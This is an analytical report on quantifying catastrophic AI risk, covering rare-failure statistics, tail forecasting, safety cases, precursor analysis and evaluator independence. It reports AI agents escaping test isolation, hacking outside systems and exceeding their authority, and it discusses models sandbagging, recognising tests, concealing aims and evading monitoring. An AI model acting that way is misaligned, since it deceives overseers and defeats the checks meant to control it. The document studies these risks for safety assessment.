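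Redundancy, the use of several components to do the same job, can lower the failure rate much further, especially if the components fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and a system follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two of them fail together. Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of this is about 3 in a trillion if the failures are independent. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

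Testing may not reveal the shared failures either. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

Copies of an AI model offer almost no redundancy of this kind, because they have the same weights. Using a different model as a monitor is more useful, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the failures were independent, an undetected dangerous action would occur in one task in a million. If the monitor instead missed half of the agent's dangerous actions, because both models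 fail in the same situations, the rate would be one in 20,000.

A formal proof can in principle rule out a failure completely. Engineers write down what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code does it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it relies on a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case.

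It is hard even to state what to prove about a neural network, because no mathematical definition covers everything that counts as dangerous advice. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because nobody individually designed the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Proofs seem more promising for the ordinary software around a model. For example, engineers might prove that a test environment blocks all internet connections, though the proof would not help if a technician configured the environment incorrectly.

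If none of this evidence is strong enough, Littlewood and Strigini say society can keep the system out of use, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They consider the last option a political decision about acceptable risk, and say engineers should not hide that decision by claiming more than their evidence supports.

### A billion queries a day

A model that receives a billion queries a day would fail ten times a day even if its failure rate were one in 100 million (10^-8). By the rule of three, the developer would need 300 million test queries without a failure to show in advance that the rate was below 10^-8. Users would send that many in about seven hours. Showing that a model will fail less than once a year takes about three years' worth of queries without a failure, so the number of tests required grows with the model's use.

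Ten failures a day may be acceptable if a failure is an insulting reply, but not if each one could destroy a company's data. A developer can save effort by testing the dangerous situations separately. If only one query in a million gives the model a chance to destroy data, and the model does so in fewer than one in 100 of these cases, the overall rate is below 10^-8. Three hundred tests of such cases without a failure would be enough to show this, while testing with ordinary queries would take 300 million. This works only if the developer has identified the dangerous cases and can reproduce them realistically.

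### Forecasting the worst queries from a small sample

Queries that produce no harmful answers in testing can still carry very different risks. One query might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one-in-1,000 chance, but a developer who tries each once will probably see no harm from either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these differences to predict failures that have not yet happened.

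They estimate a probability of failure for each query in a sample, and then study only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger. The version that Jones and colleagues use converts each probability p into a score,

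−ln(−ln p),

and assumes that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. In practice, this means that if the worst probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries increases tenfold. In the following invented example, the exponent halves.

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
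|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-8 (one in 100 million) |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 (one in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10^-2 (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10^-1 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-0.5 (32%) |

A developer with 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failure. But by extending the line through the highest scores, the developer could predict that a million queries from users will probably include one that makes the model fail about a third of the time.

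To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the sample.

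| What they forecast | Typical error with the extreme-value method | Typical error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The typical errors are large partly because some forecasts were very far off. For the worst query, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the extreme-value method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

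In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team generated complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behaviour by giving a model thousands of job descriptions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst job description was off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no job description in the sample had made the model prefer the misaligned answer. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

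Unlike the rule of three, the method can warn of a failure before anyone sees one. It is less suitable for showing that a model meets a strict limit. A tenfold error in a forecast could put a model on the wrong side of the limit, and the forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. A developer with 1,000 test queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million to cover one day of use at a billion queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would resemble the sample, but real attackers change their approach when it fails.

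### Follow-up work from 2026

The method of Jones and colleagues needs a failure probability for each query, which is expensive to measure if the failure is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, collect those answers, and calculate how much less likely the original model is to give each one. For example, 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model might be harmful. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them, its failure probability is

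200/1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1/10,000.

Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Across their experiments, their technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When they took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. In one case, paraphrasing a request raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A regulator therefore learns little from a test that uses only one wording of each request.

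Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered a single message, not agents that carry out long tasks.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only a model's answers. It approaches a rare failure in stages. Testers might first find the worst tenth of answers, then generate prompts similar to the ones that caused them and find the worst tenth of the new answers. If they repeat this once more and 20% of the final batch counts as severe, the probability is

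0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

The researchers applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But the failures they studied were extremely long or repetitive answers, which are easy to score automatically. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure rather than users, so the researchers warn against treating the results as failure rates in actual use.

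### Why test rates may not carry over to use

A model's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood notes that the reliability of an operating system varies greatly from one site to another, and that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. One company may use a model to answer questions, while another gives the same model new instructions and access to a bank account so that it can manage payments. Tests of the question-answering service would be little help in estimating how often the model will send money to the wrong person.

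One remedy is to make the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from simulated use with the rates of misbehaviour observed after release. For six of nine kinds of prohibited content, the simulation gave better estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was also more accurate than assuming the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the change was smaller. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's version of this approach also becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

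Realistic tests have a further advantage if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 95% of its tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 tasks. Its failure rate in testing would be

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000,

while in real use it would be 20 times higher. Running more of the same tests would make the wrong answer more precise. A developer could look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with carefully monitored real use, but a model might recognise a test without leaving any such sign.

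Shared failures can also make a test result look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer creates 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 3,000 times without a failure. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of scenarios that cause a failure. Treating all 3 million runs as independent would give a bound of one in a million.

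After release, failures that share a cause affect the size of accidents. A model that averages ten failures a day fails 3,650 times a year. A company can deal with these individually if they are spread out, but they could cause a disaster if they all happen on the same afternoon because thousands of agents read the same misleading web page. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator that wants to limit large accidents needs to know how failures cluster as well as how often they occur.

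### The 2026 agent incidents as data

Evidence from real incidents avoids some of these problems because nobody has to guess whether a test is realistic. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and there were other cases in which developers' agents reached outside systems. These incidents show that such failures can happen under actual working conditions, so earlier estimates that treated isolation as practically certain to hold need revision.

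It is much harder to calculate a rate from these cases. One incident in 10,000 comparable runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800 (a 95% interval). An outsider who doesn't know whether the developer did 10,000 runs or 10 million can't estimate the rate at all. Published totals also leave out any incidents that companies overlooked or did not disclose. If hundreds of copies of an agent take part in one attack, analysts should usually count it as one incident with a large effect, because the copies did not fail independently.

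The past rate may not apply to the future either. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Hugging Face hack, which should make a repeat less likely, but later models may be better at getting around safeguards. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the risk is real than it is for any particular estimate of its rate.

Tests allow a failure rate to be calculated because the total number of runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. A failure this common does not require the special statistics for rare events, and 122 runs are enough to reject a claim that the rate is below 1% under the same conditions.

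The AISI result of 8% may not hold for agent tasks in general, because evaluators often choose difficult situations and agents in ordinary use may have different tools and instructions. If several of the ten cases came from the same scenario, the true range would also be wider than 4% to 15%. Most unsanctioned actions might be trivial, or a safeguard might stop them before they cause harm. To estimate the probability of a disaster from the frequency of these actions, analysts also need to estimate how likely such an action is to lead to one.

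### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators face the same problem and use near misses to deal with it. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but operators recognised it in time. The industry did not use this warning well, and eighteen months later a similar valve failure led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Since 1979, the American regulator, the NRC, has analysed such events, which it calls accident sequence precursors. Analysts take an event tree for the plant, mark the parts that actually failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

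Take the plant with two diesel generators. Suppose the grid fails while one generator is under repair. The other generator starts, and nothing happens to the reactor. But it had a one-in-50 chance of not starting, there was a one-in-1,000 chance of contaminated fuel, and staff would have failed to restore power in time in one case out of five. The probability of core damage was therefore about

(1/50 + 1/1,000) × 1/5 = 0.0042, or one in 240.

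This near miss would be a significant precursor. If 12 such events occurred in 3,000 reactor-years, their probabilities of leading to core damage would add up to about 0.05 expected accidents. That suggests roughly one accident per 60,000 reactor-years from this kind of event, even though no core has melted. Analysts can learn about a very rare accident this way because they observe the more common first steps and calculate only the probability of the remaining ones.

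The same calculation for AI might start with agents that escape from test environments. Suppose developers report ten escapes in a year. Analysts estimate that monitoring would fail to stop one in five, that one in 50 of the remaining agents would reach a system where they could cause mass casualties, and that one in ten of those would do so. The expected frequency is

10 × 1/5 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years.

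Of the figures in this estimate, only the ten escapes were observed. In a nuclear plant, engineers can also measure how often a generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable data on how often monitoring stops an escaped agent. The steps may not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to avoid monitoring. If four in five escaped agents avoided monitoring, the estimate would rise to once in about 60 years.

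Precursor analysis would therefore require fuller reporting than a list of serious incidents:

- Developers would have to report small failures as well as harmful ones, using the same definitions, so that analysts could compare companies.
- They would have to report how many runs they carried out, for how long, and with which tools. The incident-reporting duties in American law mainly concern the incidents themselves, and without these totals analysts can't calculate a rate.
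- Each report would need to say which safeguards failed, which one finally stopped the agent, and what the agent could have reached next.
- Independent reviewers would have to search a random sample of logs for incidents that the developer had missed.

The regulator would also have to avoid punishing companies for honest reports. A developer with excellent monitoring might report 20 near misses while a careless competitor reports two. If officials took the higher count as proof of greater danger, both companies would have a reason to monitor less carefully. Random log reviews would help because they could show that the careless company had missed most of its incidents.

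Even good reporting would leave out some risks. A new model may have abilities that make an old event tree obsolete. A model that concealed its aims might also produce no near misses, which is a weakness of both precursor analysis and Weil's proposal to charge companies for near misses. A low count is therefore reassuring mainly about failures that happen gradually and that monitoring can detect.

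## Showing that a model is below the limit when estimates are uncertain

Scenario models, tests and near misses can supply estimates of an AI model's risk, but the estimates often span a factor of ten or more. Suppose a regulator allows each model at most a one-in-20,000 chance per year of contributing to an accident that kills 50 or more people, and a developer's estimates range from far below that limit to well above it. The developer then has to show that its model complies. Whether it succeeds depends on how sound its argument is, which point in the range is compared with the limit, and who judges the result.

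### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that operators in safety-critical industries have long made this kind of argument in a safety case. The operator starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case for the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The case rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, because the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. The developer of a more capable model has to argue that safeguards will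 control it, or that it can be trusted not to use its abilities harmfully. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would need these other arguments as models became more dangerous. OpenAI can hardly argue inability for Astra, which it placed in its own Critical category for cyberattacks.

To show that a model meets a numerical limit, a developer needs a more specific claim than "not unacceptable". In the following made-up example, the developer claims a yearly risk of one in 100,000.

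| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found every route that adds much to the risk | Scenario models, reviews by outside specialists | A kind of attack that nobody listed |
| Without safeguards, these routes carry a yearly risk of one in 2,000 | Capability tests, expert estimates | The model deliberately did badly in the tests |
| Safeguards remove 98% of that risk | Testers who imitate persistent attackers | A new way around the safeguards |
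| Nobody will steal the model | Security audits, simulated break-ins | An employee who copies the weights |

Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people outside the company the explicit goal of finding them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of a small piece of the cyber case. The piece had seven parts, and all of them had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer needed 99.3% confidence in every part, since

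0.993^7 = 95%.

If a safety case has seven parts, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. A full safety case might have 100 parts, and each would then need 99.95% confidence for the conclusion to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can be so sure, especially about future events. They add that this arithmetic applies when the parts are independent and must all hold. A developer can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with two separate arguments. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. The gain is much smaller if both arguments rely on the same tests.

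Confidence in a claim is different from the risk stated in the claim. A developer that is 95% confident that its model's risk is below one in 20,000 accepts a 5% chance that the risk is higher than that, perhaps by a large factor. This is different from predicting a 5% chance of disaster. The developer can be more confident in a modest claim than in a bold one, such as "no risk". Barrett and colleagues cite advice from two safety researchers, Bloomfield and Rushby, that anyone who needs to establish a probability should state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly.

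Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for aircraft software, so each developer decides how much evidence is enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that SaferAI's risk estimates could serve as evidence in safety cases, and that using ranges and Monte Carlo sampling makes high confidence achievable. That seems right for quantities in the risk model, but sampling can't reveal a missing scenario or a test in which the AI model hid its abilities.

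### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover alignment training (which aims to make a model act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. They do not cover public release or use inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

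A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. After the training team has written its case, another employee looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

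The individual vetoes are a strength because a head of safety who is not persuaded can block a decision without winning a vote. But the people who must be persuaded all work for the company. OpenAI said in November that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee such decisions, which would add an internal check but not an outside one. The company also does not appear to have told its reviewers what probability of disaster should lead to a veto. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubted that meeting them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted board members and technical staff to have vetoes too, and wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

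A developer that lacks the evidence to go ahead can pause or cancel its work, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. On 20 September a model in training got around its network isolation through a configuration flaw, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority.

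These pauses were costly, and the company cited the cost when it proposed common standards on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle how the standards would be enforced, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code.

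A failed safety case means that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous. The developer might then narrow the uses it asks permission for, strengthen the safeguards or collect more evidence. Releasing a model's weights calls for a stronger case in advance because nobody can undo the release.

### Median, mean or 95th percentile

Even a sound safety case usually ends in a range. Suppose specialists put the median risk of the model in the table at one in 100,000 a year (10^-5), which means they think the true figure is as likely to be above this as below it. They also see a 5% chance that it exceeds three in 10,000 (3 × 10^-4). If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, statisticians call the distribution lognormal. The spread of the logarithm, σ, is

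ln(3 × 10^-4 ÷ 10^-5) ÷ 1.645 = 2.07,

and the mean is

10^-5 × e^(σ²/2) = 8.5 × 10^-5.

The mean is more than eight times the median because a few very high possible values pull it up.

| Figure compared with the limit | Estimated yearly risk | Result against a limit of one in 20,000 (5 × 10^-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Mean | About 1 in 12,000 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | About 1 in 3,300 | Fails |

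If a law said only that "the estimated risk" must be below one in 20,000, the result would depend on which estimate the developer used, and a developer would naturally choose the median.

The mean is the better measure if the purpose of the limit is to keep disasters rare. Suppose 1,000 models each had this distribution of possible risks. Together they would cause an average of 0.085 disasters a year, because the minority of unexpectedly dangerous models would cause most of the harm. Using the median would put the figure at only 0.01. American nuclear regulators also use mean values when they compare risk estimates with their guidelines. But the mean depends heavily on extreme values, which specialists find hard to judge. If they doubled the 95th percentile to six in 10,000 and left the median unchanged, the mean would increase by a factor of more than 2.5, to about 2.2 × 10^-4.

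A rule based on the 95th percentile fits a strict burden of proof, since the developer has to be 95% sure that it complies. Under this rule or one based on the mean, the developer can benefit from research that reduces uncertainty. If better tests lowered the 95th percentile to one in 10,000 and left the median unchanged, the mean would fall to 2.7 × 10^-5 and the model would pass on the mean. If the 95th percentile fell to one in 25,000, the model would pass on all three measures. The developer would gain nothing from this research under a median rule, because the median would stay the same.

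But a percentile rule can miss a small chance of a very large risk. Suppose reviewers are 96% sure that a model is practically harmless, and see a 4% chance that it conceals its aims and has a one-in-100 yearly chance of causing a disaster. The 95th percentile is close to zero, but the mean is

0.04 × 1/100 = 1 in 2,500,

eight times the limit. Regulators would do best to apply the limit to the mean and use the 95th percentile as an additional test where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

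### When the argument itself is wrong

A range can also be misleading because it usually covers only the doubts that the analysts thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability if the argument is correct. The theory may be wrong, the model of the problem may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. All three possibilities belong in the total:

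risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of one in a million. Reviewers see a 1% chance of a flaw that would make the risk one in 1,000. The corrected risk is

0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 = 1.1 × 10^-5,

or 11 times the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its calculation until it claimed one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. Cutting the chance of a flaw to 0.1% would help far more, since the total would drop to two in a million.

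Physicists met this problem when critics asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance of an error in the reasoning was surely far greater than that, so the figure is little help in estimating the overall risk. Such an error occurred in 1954, when American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

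The correction has an awkward consequence for safety cases. If a flawed case means a risk of one in 1,000, then 95% confidence in the case leaves

0.05 × 10^-3 = 5 × 10^-5,

which uses up the whole limit of one in 20,000 before the developer has counted any ordinary risk.

A developer could reasonably object that the correction relies on two more guesses, and that a critic can put any model over the limit by imagining a bad enough flaw. Reviewers could estimate the chance of a flaw partly from earlier safety cases. If they had found serious mistakes in three of 60, 5% would be a fair starting point, though it would leave out mistakes that nobody found. They could also plant errors to see how many a review catches, as SaferAI did on a small scale. Reviewers have less evidence for estimating the risk if the argument fails, but the developer can reduce that risk, for example by making sure that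 it can stop a run quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI says its new "control room" can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

### Expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe

For ransomware, incident records at least limit how wrong an estimate can be. There are no such records for a loss of control that kills most of humanity or leaves it permanently powerless. The available figures are opinions, and they vary with who is asked and how the question is worded.

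| Who and when | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, survey of autumn 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
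| Other researchers in the same survey | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists, forecasting tournament of 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| People with strong forecasting records, same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

AP reported Amodei's figure. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Amodei gave no period, and his phrase could cover outcomes much milder than extinction. The two survey answers are also inconsistent, because respondents gave a higher probability to the outcome resulting from an inability to control AI than to it resulting from AI advances in any way, which includes loss of control. Different respondents answered each question, and mentioning a specific cause may have made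 the outcome easier to imagine.

Homeland Security News Wire's article on AI and nuclear risk takes the view that such numbers are not evidence. It accepts that people with access to the most capable models may raise serious possibilities, such as Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. But it calls for analysts to examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequences separately, because otherwise an invented probability of a large enough harm could justify almost any precaution.

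*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on uncertain estimates with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings about launching it in the cold. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection is that tiny probabilities would then forbid almost everything. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this won't persuade a sceptic who doubts those claims. The *Challenger* engineers also had better evidence than most people have about superintelligence, because they had seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

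The figures do seem to be useful evidence, because they show that many well-informed people do not consider the risk negligible. A developer therefore can't treat it as zero merely because nobody has measured it. The disagreement between the estimates would not matter if the limit were very strict. The lowest estimate in the table, 0.38% by 2100, is about one in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million. But all these estimates concern AI in general over decades. A developer can accept them all and still maintain that its next model adds almost nothing to the risk. None of the surveys could show whether that is true, so a regulator would still need a safety case for the particular model.

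### The demand that companies publish their numbers

Developers have rarely offered their own risk estimates for particular models. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want them to. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but the opinions in the series are the writers' own. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and some of the companies have since revised theirs. Like Stelling and colleagues, they found that no company stated how much risk it would accept. They also found that none described a process for estimating the risk.

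Collman and colleagues ask developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or have no adequate safeguard against it, and then state how much risk remains. They object, for example, that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In their view, Anthropic could have justified the omission with a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage. They want Anthropic to publish estimates for every source of risk, including sources nobody has thought of, and show that the total justifies continuing.

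If companies published their risk estimates, critics would say the numbers were wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing, since critics can't correct an unpublished estimate. They believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and they expect the companies' figures to look weak in public. But their demand doesn't depend on that belief, because a developer that considers the risk negligible could also publish its reasons.

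The demand is weakest for unforeseen hazards. No calculation supports an estimate of 0.1% for everything the company has overlooked, and readers may mistake it for a measurement. A company could make that mistake less likely by listing the figure separately, with a wide range, much like the correction for a flawed argument. It would also be unfair to expect one company to go first, because investors and plaintiffs' lawyers would probably punish a company that published an estimate of 5% while its less honest rivals published nothing. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of this disadvantage.

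### Accidents that come from interactions

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more fundamental reason for distrusting the sum of many small estimates. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that a problem spreads before anyone can intervene. In these systems, small failures that would be harmless on their own combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

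A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. A fault tree includes only the combinations that engineers recognise as dangerous, so accurate data on every part would not help with a combination they missed. Adding safeguards may not help much either, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. AI agents that use software tools and exchange messages with each other seem to have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Unlike mechanical parts, they can also look for weaknesses in their surroundings.

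Critics of Perrow's theory point to organisations that run complex, dangerous systems with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attribute this to constant training, open reporting of mistakes, and giving junior staff the authority to stop an operation. Airline travel also became much safer as aircraft became more complex. The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so neither a good record nor a bad one can easily refute it. It is more convincing as a reason to expect estimates to be too low than as proof that they are useless. It is also a reason to choose designs that loosen the coupling, such as keeping agents in separate groups and slowing down irreversible actions.

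### Evaluators and the incentive to report low numbers

A risk limit gives a developer a financial reason to produce a low estimate, and it can do so without anyone lying. Suppose a model's true risk is twice the limit, but the estimates are so uncertain that one honest evaluator in four would put it below. If the developer can consult five evaluators and submit the report it likes best, the chance of getting at least one passing estimate is

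1 − 0.75^5 = 76%.

A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to register every evaluation before it starts and to submit all the results.

Payment can also bias an evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The lesson should partly apply to AI, but an estimate of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions, so an AI evaluator who understated the risk would be less likely to be caught.

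### Government review, embedded evaluators, peer review and insurance

Government reviewers do not depend on the developer for income, and a legislature can give them the power to demand documents and block a release. But Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that governments do not yet have the technical capacity or speed to oversee frontier AI on their own. Government reviewers may also want their country's companies to stay ahead.

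In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside the companies. They could watch a training run as it happened and see failures that never reach a published report. The danger is that they come to depend on the company's goodwill. David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that this arrangement lacks the necessary independence. A central fund, fixed terms and a right to report directly to the regulator would help. Outsiders can also review a company's finished argument, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and Redwood Research did in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood wants to do more such reviews. Outside review makes a company's argument easier to challenge, but the reviewers depend on the company for much of the evidence.

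Victor prefers peer review modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer over nearly five decades. He argues that reviewers from the industry know what to look for, and that reviewers who don't know can be worse than having no reviewers. Mowshowitz says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027, though it is not clear whether that body would inspect its members in this way.

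Peer review would be harder to arrange for AI because companies would hesitate to lend key employees or show trade secrets to a rival. Live Science warns that competitors who set rules together may form a cartel or use safety for public relations, and says that private oversight works only within a system of public authority. INPO's members knew that a government regulator could shut down a plant. Victor himself thinks that the American government has lost much of its ability to intervene credibly in AI, so AI may lack one of the conditions for INPO's success.

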